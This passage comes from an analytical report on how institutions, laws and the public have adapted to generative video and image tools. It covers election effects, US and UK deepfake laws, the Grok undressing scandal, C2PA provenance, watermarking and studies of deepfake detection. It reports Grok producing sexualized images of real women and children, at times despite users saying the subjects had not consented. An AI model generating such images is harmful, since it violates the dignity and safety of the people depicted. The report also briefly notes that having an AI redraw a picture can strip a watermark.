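The harm was low from the start, which weakens the obvious explanation for those who favor early exposure, that two years of seeing AI video had taught voters to discount it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people voiced much the same fears before the American election of 2020, when few voters had ever seen a deepfake, and that those fears did not come true either. If unpracticed voters were hard to sway in 2020 and 2024, practice is not needed to explain why they were hard to sway in 2026. Learning may still have helped, for instance by preventing harm that better tools would otherwise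 have caused, but we cannot tell from the election results.

There were also signs that some people had not adapted. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, saying that legitimate outlets had published some of this material. Editors at these outlets were fooled more than seven years after OpenAI warned about artificial news stories in its announcement of GPT-2.

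The tools of 2024 may also have been too poor to deceive many people. That explanation was reasonable at the time, especially for video, but it looks weaker after the 2026 midterms, when campaigns had far better generators and the results were still undramatic. Paid ads are a limited test, though, because viewers of an attack ad usually know that somebody is trying to persuade them. An anonymous clip of a candidate taking a bribe, posted the night before the vote, would depend much more on realism, so the midterms provide little evidence of how voters would react to a convincing one.

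Kapoor and Narayanan favor an explanation based on demand. In their view, false political stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with the message and so are not very critical of it. A misleading caption is enough for these people, and people on the other side will reject even a very realistic fake video. A cheaper generator adds to the supply of fakes, but they compete for the same limited audience.

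Kapoor and Narayanan's account fits the record best. It explains why crude fakes were so common in 2024, and why much better tools and at least $187 million in spending had no obvious effect in 2026. It does less to explain why campaigns bought AI ads eagerly, perhaps because generating a scene costs less than filming it. Kapoor and Narayanan think their account applies best to close races in polarized countries where the main parties can reach voters about equally well. They exclude scams, where a more realistic video could well fool more victims, and regard fake sexual images and the liar's dividend as real dangers.

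If the elections were calm mainly because demand was low, the calm can't be credited to any release policy. The votes would probably have come out the same whether OpenAI had released Sora in full in February 2024 or kept it private until 2027. The case for early exposure would have to rest on whether it reduces the harms that do depend on the technology, such as scams and sexual deepfakes.

A company that releases a generator to make people pay attention is counting on some alarm, and alarming people can be harmful. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, argues that alarmist talk about AI could reduce people's trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

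### What staggered access could test

Most of the evidence on release policies lacks a comparison group, because a capability usually arrives everywhere at about the same time. OpenAI's Sora launches were partial exceptions. The first Sora reached subscribers in most countries before those in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and the Sora 2 app opened in the United States and Canada before other countries. It is unclear whether any researcher has used either delay to compare countries.

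Such a study would measure how well people tell real videos from fake ones in both groups of countries, before the launch and again before the second group gets access. If X₀ and X₁ are the average scores in the early countries before and after the launch, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the scores in the waiting countries at the same times, the estimated effect of early access is

E = (X₁ − X₀) − (Y₁ − Y₀)

Subtracting the change in the waiting countries removes whatever would have happened anyway, such as learning from news coverage. Suppose the score is the percentage of genuine videos that people accept minus the percentage of fakes they accept. In a hypothetical case where it rose from 20 to 30 points in the United States and from 20 to 26 in Britain, early access would have added 4 points. This score is useful because it doesn't rise when people simply become more suspicious of all videos. If they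 go from accepting 80 percent of genuine videos and 60 percent of fakes to accepting 60 and 40 percent, their score stays at 20.

The method works only if the two groups' scores would have changed equally without the launch, which researchers could check by seeing whether they did so in several earlier years. Researchers should also include fakes from other generators in the test, since someone who has only learned to recognize Sora's style has gained little. And they would need to count institutional changes, such as banks dropping voice login or newsrooms starting to check uploaded video, because most defenses that work regardless of the generator are institutional.

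The largest difficulty is that people can watch generated videos in countries where they cannot use the generator. People in Paris could watch Sora clips on TikTok on the day Americans made them, so comparing countries would mostly show the effect of using a generator, not of seeing its output. That would still be worth knowing, since OpenAI has long claimed that firsthand use helps people join the debate. The gap in access might also be too short, because OpenAI said it intended to expand the Sora 2 app quickly, and a legislature or a bank is unlikely to change its rules in a few weeks.

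OpenAI's invitations could have supported a better experiment. Thousands of people in the same country wanted the app and had to wait. If the company had chosen at random who got in first, researchers could have compared the two groups after a month or two without worrying about differences in law, language or news coverage. OpenAI justifies its releases by what society learns from them, and it could have run this test at little expense.

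## How long laws, labels and court rules have taken

Laws, technical standards and court rules leave dated records, so their progress is easier to time than changes in public habits. For each one, we can ask when someone first warned the public, when harm became widespread, when an institution adopted a defense, and when anyone enforced it. Laws against sexual deepfakes have the longest record, because people started using face-swapping software to abuse women almost as soon as it existed.

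### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which famous actresses' faces replaced the performers'. Press coverage that December drew wide attention, and in January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a free program for making such videos at home. No company released the technology in stages. The demonstration, the first victims and wide access all came within about two months, which left almost no time to prepare.

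Early face-swapping software trained a neural network to redraw the victim's face with the pose, expression and lighting of another person's face in a video. This usually took hundreds of photographs of the victim, which are easy to find for an actress but not for most private people. Later "nudify" apps needed only one photograph, which put anyone with a photograph on social media at risk.

In July 2019, 18 months after FakeApp appeared, Virginia became the first state to act when it extended a 2014 law against sharing intimate pictures without consent to cover images altered to show a real person. California passed a law that October letting victims sue. Virginia could move quickly because, like the FCC in its robocall ruling, it only had to widen an existing law. But many states had no such law. Federal law also generally protected websites from liability for their users' posts, so a site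 could leave a picture up even after a court had punished the person who made it.

Congress took much longer to act. In October 2023, girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nudes of them. Three months later, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. That was 19 months after the school cases, but more than seven years after the public first learned about sexual deepfakes.

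The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. This ban took effect immediately. The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image, and any identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a procedure for these requests.

Prosecutors won their first conviction under the Act in April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that the defendant, James Strahler of Ohio, had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models to make over 700 illegal images. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’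 Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The length of the sentence is weak evidence about the new law, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a site removes more pictures than convicting one user, but it doesn't stop people from making new ones.

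The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. When these began on May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that don't comply. It also sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. A platform faces a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC reminded companies that they had had a year to prepare and said it was investigating violations. Four months later, the agency was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and there is no sign so far of a penalty against a platform.

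From January 2018, Americans waited 18 months for the first state law against sexual deepfakes, 88 months for a federal one, and 100 months for a right to have the images taken down. Victims can use that right only after someone has published the image and they have found it.

### Grok and the responses to it

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X. In late 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, users were getting Grok to undress women and children in photographs and produce realistic fakes. The images appeared on X, where the people pictured and anyone who knew them could see them.

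Grok made sexualized images on a large scale, though estimates vary. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of these people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors online abuse, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images of women and children in a matter of days, according to LexisNexis. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days. Not all of these images were illegal, since laws on intimate images may not cover someone in a swimsuit.

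Undressing apps had existed since 2019, but Grok put the same capability inside a social network, where abusers had a ready audience. By then, lawmakers and companies had had eight years of warning.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026. Four days later, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that people could still reach similar tools elsewhere, including on Grok's website. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, according to Ofcom (2026), X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

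The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26 into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its network (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Malaysia and Indonesia had both temporarily blocked Grok (Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026)).

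Britain also had a criminal law almost ready. Sharing sexual deepfakes was already illegal there, and in June 2025 Parliament had passed a law against creating them or asking someone to create them, but the government had not yet brought it into force. It did so on February 6, 2026, about a month after the first complaints. Drafting and passing a new law would have taken far longer.

Another British law, the Online Safety Act, had a gap. In its February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act mainly covers services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. It covers X because users share images there, but it usually doesn't cover a picture that someone makes in a private conversation with the standalone Grok chatbot. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the chatbot's creation of illegal images, although it was still considering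 whether xAI had broken rules on keeping children away from pornography. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out, but designed it mostly for social networks.

By October, Ofcom was about to decide whether X had met its legal duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in the middle of that month, nine months after it began. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still making sexualized images of people, even when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented. In September, Ofcom (2026) had also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

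Other lawmakers targeted the tools themselves. In May 2026, European negotiators agreed to amend the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and in July xAI sued to block it. Even a law passed quickly after a scandal may not protect anyone if a court strikes it down. The technology writer Mike Masnick condemned both the apps and Grok, but thought Minnesota's law was so broad that it was clearly unconstitutional. He also wrote that norms take time to form and that a badly drafted law does not help them. Photographers had also objected that the 1912 bill against fake photographs was too broad.

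### How signed records and hidden watermarks work

Laws against sexual images apply whether or not viewers know a picture is fake. For other kinds of synthetic media, companies and governments have put much of their effort into marking files to show where they came from.

A signed record is a kind of provenance data. The main standard for such data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Cameras, generators and editing programs that support the standard attach a signed record to each file.

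1. The software writes a list of statements, such as which tool made the file, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key belonging to the company that makes the tool.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and confirms that the key belongs to a company it trusts.

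If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the hashes no longer match. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file can contain its whole history. The signature shows who vouches for the record's statements, but not whether the scene in the picture happened.

The record is attached to the image but is not part of the picture itself, so a screenshot does not capture it, and some social networks discard it when they recompress uploads. A missing record therefore proves very little, especially since most genuine photographs have never had one.

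A hidden watermark is a pattern in the picture itself. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add the mark and another to find it. A simpler textbook method shows why a change that nobody can see can still be detected. Suppose a secret key divides 200,000 pixels at random into two equal groups. The generator makes every pixel in one group one step brighter, on a scale of 256, and every pixel in the other group one step darker.

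In an unmarked picture, the average brightness of the two groups would differ only by chance. If individual pixels vary with a standard deviation of σ, and each group has n pixels, the typical size of that chance difference is

σ × √(2/n)

With σ = 50 and n = 100,000, it is about 0.22. The watermark adds a difference of 2, about nine times as large, so someone with the key can detect the mark with near certainty. Someone without the key does not know which pixels to compare.

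A screenshot or mild compression changes the averages very little. Cropping or resizing would defeat this simple version because the pixels would no longer line up with the key. Systems like SynthID use networks trained to handle such changes, but an attacker can still try to destroy the mark, for instance by having another AI model redraw the picture. A watermark also holds much less information than a signed record. It may reveal only which company's generator made the file, and people need access to a detector to read it.

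### A standard that was ready before the generators

Provenance data is the best example of people acting on a warning before a capability spread. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) dates the start of this work to 2020, when Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the *New York Times* led an effort to attach signed data to pictures. The C2PA formed in February 2021 and published the first full version of its standard in January 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion gave ordinary people wide access to realistic image generation. According to Leibowicz, efforts to govern synthetic media had grown around 2019 because of the approaching American election rather than a major scandal, although sexual deepfakes had already drawn attention to the technology.

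AI companies were slow to add provenance data to generated media, and platforms were slow to keep and display it. In July 2023, the White House published voluntary commitments in which large AI companies promised to develop ways of marking generated content. Google launched its SynthID watermark the next month and later extended it to audio, video and text. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its DALL·E images in early 2024. Since November 2025, people have been able to ask Google's Gemini app whether an image contains the SynthID watermark.

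The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, newsrooms and civil society groups, collected reports from organizations that had signed up to its voluntary guidance on synthetic media. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) compared 11 of them in *From Principles to Practices*. The dating app Bumble wrote that the C2PA standard could solve its problem of detecting fake profile pictures, but only if the whole industry supported it. TikTok wrote that it could detect and label AI content more easily if the companies building generators marked more of it.

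These reports show why years of warning did not produce a working label. A generator company gains little by marking its images if social networks discard the marks, and social networks have little reason to display marks that few images carry, so each company can see what is needed and still prefer to wait for the others. OpenAI also warned in its report that the public and policymakers might trust these signals too much.

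Independent tests have found that many image generators do not mark their output adequately and that platforms often fail to label AI-made posts. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38 percent had an adequate machine-readable mark. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. That month the publication Indicator reported that platforms had labeled only about 30 percent of the 516 AI-made posts it had uploaded. These results are more than a year old, and some companies may have improved since, but most of the companies had promised labels well before the tests.

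Legislators have now turned some of these promises into duties, although they have postponed several of the dates.

| Law | Who must act | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies launching new generators, by marking output | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Act | Companies whose generators were already on sale, by marking output | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
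| California AI Transparency Act | Large generator companies, by marking output and offering a free detection tool | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | Large online platforms, by showing users the provenance data in a file | January 1, 2027 | Unchanged |

The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on sale until February 2027 to comply. In May 2026, negotiators settled on the December date instead. The EU also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with exceptions and lighter rules for some uses, such as art and satire.

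California's duty on platforms matters most for the acclimatization rationale, because it addresses the failure the *Washington Post* found. If platforms comply from the first day, people will have gone without this protection for about 52 months after Stable Diffusion's release, even though the technical standard predates that release. The duty won't help with images from open-weight models if users have removed the marks.

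### A court rule held in reserve

American courts already had a rule for authenticating photographs and recordings when AI fakes arrived, but its standard is low. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who says they recognize the voice is usually enough, but a good clone could fool that witness.

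A committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules has been considering deepfakes since 2023. It wrote a possible addition, Rule 901(c), under which the person challenging a recording would first have to offer evidence from which a court could find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate it. If the challenger succeeded, the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than usual.

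The first step protects against the liar's dividend, because without it any defendant caught on video could call the recording a deepfake and force the other side to pay for an expert. Under the second step, a weak witness would no longer be enough to get a suspicious recording before the jury.

In May 2025, the committee decided to keep this text in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, because courts had seen few deepfakes and judges seemed able to handle them under the existing rules. It went ahead with a different proposal, Rule 707, which covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine. For example, a party might offer a program's estimate of a car's speed without calling an expert to defend it. The judge would have to apply the tests used for human experts, asking whether the program had enough data, used a reliable method, and applied it properly to the case. Public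 comment on Rule 707 closed in February 2026.

Neither text was in force by December 2026. The rulemaking procedure is deliberately slow. A proposal is normally published in August and open for comment for six months. It then needs approval from two committees, from the federal judiciary's governing body and from the Supreme Court. If Congress does not object, it takes effect on December 1 two years after the year of publication. If many deepfakes reached the courts, the committee would already have a draft, but a rule would still take more than two years unless the judiciary shortened the procedure.

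In September 2025, a California judge dismissed a housing case, without needing a new rule, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Louisiana has gone further with a law, in force since August 2025, that requires lawyers to take reasonable care to check that their evidence is genuine. These examples fit Cheng's view that courts may need no special rule, but they involve fakes that somebody noticed, and there would be no record of a fake that fooled both the lawyers and the judge.

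### What people recall doing with the time

Leibowicz interviewed 23 people who had worked on synthetic media policy. Thirteen came from companies, newsrooms and civil society groups that had taken part in Partnership on AI projects, and ten were government policymakers from North America and Europe. They recalled feeling that they had more time between 2017 and 2022. WITNESS, a human rights organization, described its approach in those years as "prepare and not panic". After ChatGPT came out, pressure from the press and governments made the interviewees feel they had to write rules without complete evidence.

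They had used some of the time to help Facebook run the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognizes fake videos. The winning program was right about only 65 percent of videos it had not seen before. Several years later, a civil society interviewee was surprised by how little detection had improved. Someone from a media organization had concluded that it would be unethical to use such detectors at all, apparently because attackers can learn to evade them. Although the competition did not produce a dependable defense, people could learn from it early on not to rely on detectors.

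The calmer years also gave people time to build trust. Leibowicz argues that the Partnership on AI's work had an effect because people from different sectors had got to know one another and studied the problem before governments began to regulate. A company interviewee called voluntary guidelines an important first step towards agreement and thought lawmakers should use the lessons from them. As policymaking sped up, early and continuing conversations between sectors became harder to arrange. A civil society interviewee also noticed that technology companies' willingness to take part had changed, partly because of the threat of regulation.

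Others thought the voluntary work had achieved little by itself. One policymaker said that "voluntary commitments are all bogus" because nobody enforces them. A company employee who had worked on such commitments said they did not motivate people to act. C2PA data has spread slowly, which supports both views.

These recollections call for some caution. Leibowicz works at the Partnership on AI and led both projects her interviewees joined, which she discloses. People who volunteer for such projects probably think well of them. They may also remember 2017 to 2022 as calm only because the following years were so hectic, and those years were not at all calm for the women whose faces appeared in pornographic videos.

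Several interview participants also said that harmful uses appear before most beneficial ones because abuse does not require the technology to work well. A medical chatbot has to be reliable, but an abuser can still use a tool that gets one fake in three wrong. One policymaker thought that even GPT-2 was good enough to cause harm, although OpenAI found little sign of misuse in 2019. Sexual deepfakes are a stronger example, since crude face swaps were already humiliating people in 2018. If a weak version is good enough for abuse, staged release exposes people to the harm early and mainly delays the uses that need higher quality.

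### Whether warning or harm set the pace

The dates for these defenses support two different accounts of what the years of warning achieved.

| Defense | First wide warning | Widespread harm | Adoption | Enforcement | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crime of publishing sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | From 2018 | Virginia, July 2019; Congress, May 2025 | First federal conviction, April 2026 | Abuse of celebrities, then of schoolgirls |
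| US duty on platforms to remove them | December 2017 | From 2018 | May 2025 | From May 2026, with no sign yet of a penalty | The same |
| British crime of creating them | December 2017 | From 2018 | June 2025 | In force from February 2026 | Campaigns over earlier abuse, then Grok |
| Provenance data | By 2020 | From 2022 | C2PA standard, January 2022 | EU and California duties from August 2026 | Concern about the 2020 election |
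| US federal evidence rule on deepfakes | By 2023 | None known | Draft held in reserve since May 2025 | None | None yet |

One account is that early warnings led to drafts, standards and working relationships that made later action faster. Britain's new offense took effect about a month after the Grok scandal because Parliament had already passed it. The EU and California could require companies to mark files partly because engineers had spent years developing ways to do it. In April 2021, before the public could use a good image generator, the European Commission had already proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes.

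On the second account, institutions waited until people had been hurt. Congress had known about sexual deepfakes since 2018 but passed a law only after schoolgirls and a pop star had been targeted. Britain left its deepfake offense unused for seven months, until Grok caused an outcry. Legislators required provenance marks only after convincing fakes had become common. Courts have seen few fakes and have adopted no federal rule on them.

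Both accounts can be right because they concern different terms in the formula U = S + d − A. Harm usually determined S, the month when serious work on a binding defense began. Earlier preparation reduced d, the time it took to finish. A warning that shortens the work from three years to one is valuable, but if the work begins only after a scandal, the warning doesn't protect the people harmed before then.

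The C2PA standard is an exception to the second account, because companies began work on it before realistic image generators had spread. They didn't need a law to do so, and some expected to benefit. Adobe sells editing software to photographers who want credit for their work, and newsrooms want readers to trust their pictures. Social networks had weaker reasons to join, and their part of the system was the part that failed the tests in 2025.

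A company's decision to delay a generator had little to do with any of this. The warning about sexual deepfakes came from an anonymous abuser and the journalists who reported on him, and the C2PA standard was largely a response to fear of election fakes. Advance notice of a legal duty also does not guarantee compliance. Platforms knew for a year exactly what the Take It Down Act would require and when, which is far more than anyone has learned from a preview of a generator, yet the FTC still warned a dozen websites as soon as the duty began.

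## Experiments and surveys on whether people adapt

The case for early exposure assumes that people who see generated images and videos get better at judging them, but exposure might only make people more doubtful.

### Discernment and suspicion

Suppose a viewer labels 50 percent of fake clips and 10 percent of genuine clips as fake, and a year later labels 70 percent of the fake clips and 30 percent of the genuine ones as fake. A test that used only fake clips would show a 20-point improvement, but the viewer's discernment, measured as the gap between the two rates, is 40 points in both years.

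When half the clips in a test are fake, a person's accuracy is 50 percent plus half the gap between the share of fake clips and the share of genuine clips they call fake, so this viewer would score 70 percent in both years. Outside a test, most clips are genuine, so the extra suspicion in the second year would cause more errors than it prevents. Among 1,000 clips of which 10 are fake, the viewer would catch two more fakes in the second year than in the first, but would wrongly reject 297 genuine clips instead of 99.

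Psychologists often use a related measure called d′ (d-prime), which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve before subtracting. By that measure, the viewer got slightly worse, dropping from 1.28 to 1.05. The two measures usually agree, but they can differ when suspicion changes this much.

### How well people spot fakes

Studies published up to 2024 suggest that most people did little better than guess when trying to detect deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5 percent, and the margin of error included the 50 percent expected from guessing. People did slightly better on video (57 percent) than on images (53 percent).

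Generators have improved a lot since then. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips from seven recent video generators and on two collections made with face-swapping and talking-head software. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and judged each one real or fake. The last column of the table shows the discernment gap, calculated from the published rates.

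| Clips | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++, face swaps and talking heads | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50.0 |
| DeepSpeak v2, mostly talking heads | 69.8% | 27.2% | 42.6 |
| All seven recent generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 24.0% | 52.5 |
| Google's Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 24.0% | 23.5 |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a frame of a real video | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1.2 |

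The viewers were better at telling fake clips from genuine ones than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe 52.6 percent as barely above chance, because the viewers called only 24 percent of genuine clips fake. But they could barely tell the difference when LTX 2.3, an open model, had animated a frame from a real video. Clips from Grok Imagine, which came out two months before LTX 2.3, were about as easy to spot as the older face swaps. Each generator's figure rests on only about 100 to 130 judgments, but the differences between generators are too large to be mostly chance.

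*Synthetic Realities* (2026) found that people also doubted real footage. Viewers identified 43 percent of videos generated from text as AI-made, but they said the same of 36 percent of genuine videos, a gap of only seven points. They mistook genuine footage of natural scenery for AI-made video about half the time.

Results for still images range even more widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54 percent accuracy among 165 people, and those who took the test again improved little. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, as a careful deceiver would. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports 85 percent accuracy among 1,664 people who judged portraits from two leading generators of mid-2025. Two-thirds of the portraits were AI-made, so a participant could have scored well above 50 percent by calling nearly everything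 fake.

Images from newer generators can be easier to spot than images from older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that untrained people recognized faces from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as fake more often than faces from StyleGAN2, a program from 2020. People easily noticed that the recent images often looked too polished, while the older program's mistakes were small and local. The study used unretouched images from each generator.

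These tests used different fakes, so neither the rise from about 55 percent in the older studies to 85 percent in Kim and Kim's nor the fall to 52.6 percent for recent video shows whether people are learning. Separating changes in viewers from changes in generators would require testing new groups of people on the same fakes each year.

Kim and Kim do provide one piece of evidence that early exposure helps. Participants who said they encountered AI more often were more accurate, though the correlation was modest among people who took the test on a phone (0.25) and weak among those on a computer (0.13). Exposure may not have improved anyone's judgment, since people who are good with images may also seek out AI tools. Accuracy also declined with age, and among phone users, differences in exposure accounted for only about a twentieth of that decline.

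### What training achieves

Deliberate training helps, at least for a while. Across the studies Diel and colleagues combined, accuracy was about 65 percent when people had training, feedback or software to help them. In a later meta-analysis of face images, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found 62 percent accuracy in such experiments.

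*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans. The participants then judged 15 images and returned two weeks later to judge 15 new ones.

| Training | Fakes recognized right afterwards | Difference from no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | |
| Written tips on common flaws | 68.8% | +7.5 points |
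| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | +13.0 points |
| A game about finding flaws | 65.7% | Not significant |
| Practice with feedback on each answer | 60.0% | Not significant |
| An explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | Not significant |

After two weeks, no trained group did significantly better than the untrained group. About a quarter of the participants did not return, and the study could have missed a small lasting benefit, but most of the 13-point gain had probably disappeared.

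Geissler and colleagues write in their abstract that the training maintained trust in real images, but their results don't establish this. They tested whether each trained group's accuracy on genuine images stayed within five points of the untrained group's, and the tests were inconclusive. For the most effective training, the plausible difference ranged from about −1 to 9 points. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a smaller experiment with 184 people. A short course raised overall accuracy by 2.8 points compared with no training but made people worse at recognizing real faces, so part of its effect was to make them more suspicious.

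The feedback group did not improve, even though it got more information than ordinary early exposure provides, because someone scrolling past generated videos rarely learns which ones were fake. Geissler and colleagues also found that untrained people did not get better from having taken the test before.

Other experiments with feedback had better results. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people told after each answer whether they were right averaged 59 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent for people who weren't told. That experiment used only faces, while Geissler and colleagues used a mix of portraits, everyday scenes and invented news events, which have fewer flaws in common. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, feedback combined with advice on what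 to look for helped ordinary viewers about as much as people with exceptional face recognition. Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance because they tended to mistake AI faces for real ones.

### Whether practice on weak fakes helps with strong ones

New generators correct old flaws, as Sora 2 did, so early exposure works as training only if practice on current fakes helps people detect later ones. The experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They randomly assigned 524 people to one of two kinds of training. One was a five-minute video and ten practice questions about flaws in the output of five generators, and the other was a shorter video and five questions about a single generator. Each participant then judged new images from one generator. The table shows average accuracy on single images before and after training.

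| Generator and year | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, 2020 | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3, 2021 | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD, 2023 | 72.8% to 77.3% | 70.0% to 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2024 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

General training helped most with the oldest generator. It made no real difference with GPT-5, and people judging Stable Diffusion images got worse after it. Training on the flaws of a specific generator helped in every case. When 342 of the participants took the test again five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test.

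Guo and colleagues' catalog of flaws suggests why the general lessons did not help with the newest faces. They examined 100 images from each program. Among images with visible earrings, the earrings were mismatched in more than half of those from each of the three older programs and in none of those from GPT-5. Badly drawn teeth appeared in images from all three older programs but neither of the two newer ones. More than half of the GPT-5 images had an idealized look, which the older programs' images lacked. Someone who had spent years learning from the older faces would therefore have looked for the wrong clues in the newest ones.

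This is still indirect evidence, because each person saw test images from only one generator. A direct experiment would train people on images from an old generator and test them on images from a new one. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, although the case for early exposure depends heavily on what one would show.

Detection software has a similar problem. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a standard 2019 collection of face manipulations. They scored each by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best scored 94 percent on the Celeb-DF++ collection but only 50 percent on clips from the seven recent generators. When the team retrained another detector on one recent generator, its score rose from 67 to 97 percent on Grok's clips and from 77 to 96 percent on Veo's. Retraining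 it on a different generator slightly lowered its average score. Training on one generator can therefore help software detect clips from some others. People may differ, since the LTX clips that fooled them most were among the easier ones for several detectors.

### Being influenced by a video one knows is fake

Viewers may not ignore what a video shows even when they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 673 people in total. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that this particular video had been identified as a deepfake. A comparison group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession.

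In the first experiment, 53 percent of the warned participants thought the official was guilty because of the video, compared with 12 percent of those who could not hear the confession. Some of the warned participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 54 percent of them still relied on it to judge him guilty. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and half of those who accepted that it was fake still relied on it.

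The warnings still reduced the video's influence. In the second experiment, a warning cut the share who judged the official guilty because of the fake video from 86 to 47 percent. But the same warning also cut the share from 90 to 66 percent when the recording was genuine, so a false label can help a guilty person.

The second experiment also included a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less sure of the official's guilt, even when the video was real. Their certainty fell more when the video was fake, so the reminder might have helped people tell real from fake as well as making them more doubtful, but with only about 40 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because they might make people cynical about all video.

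The fictional setting is a weakness of these experiments. Participants knew the official did not exist, and some may have taken the confession as part of the plot whether or not the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

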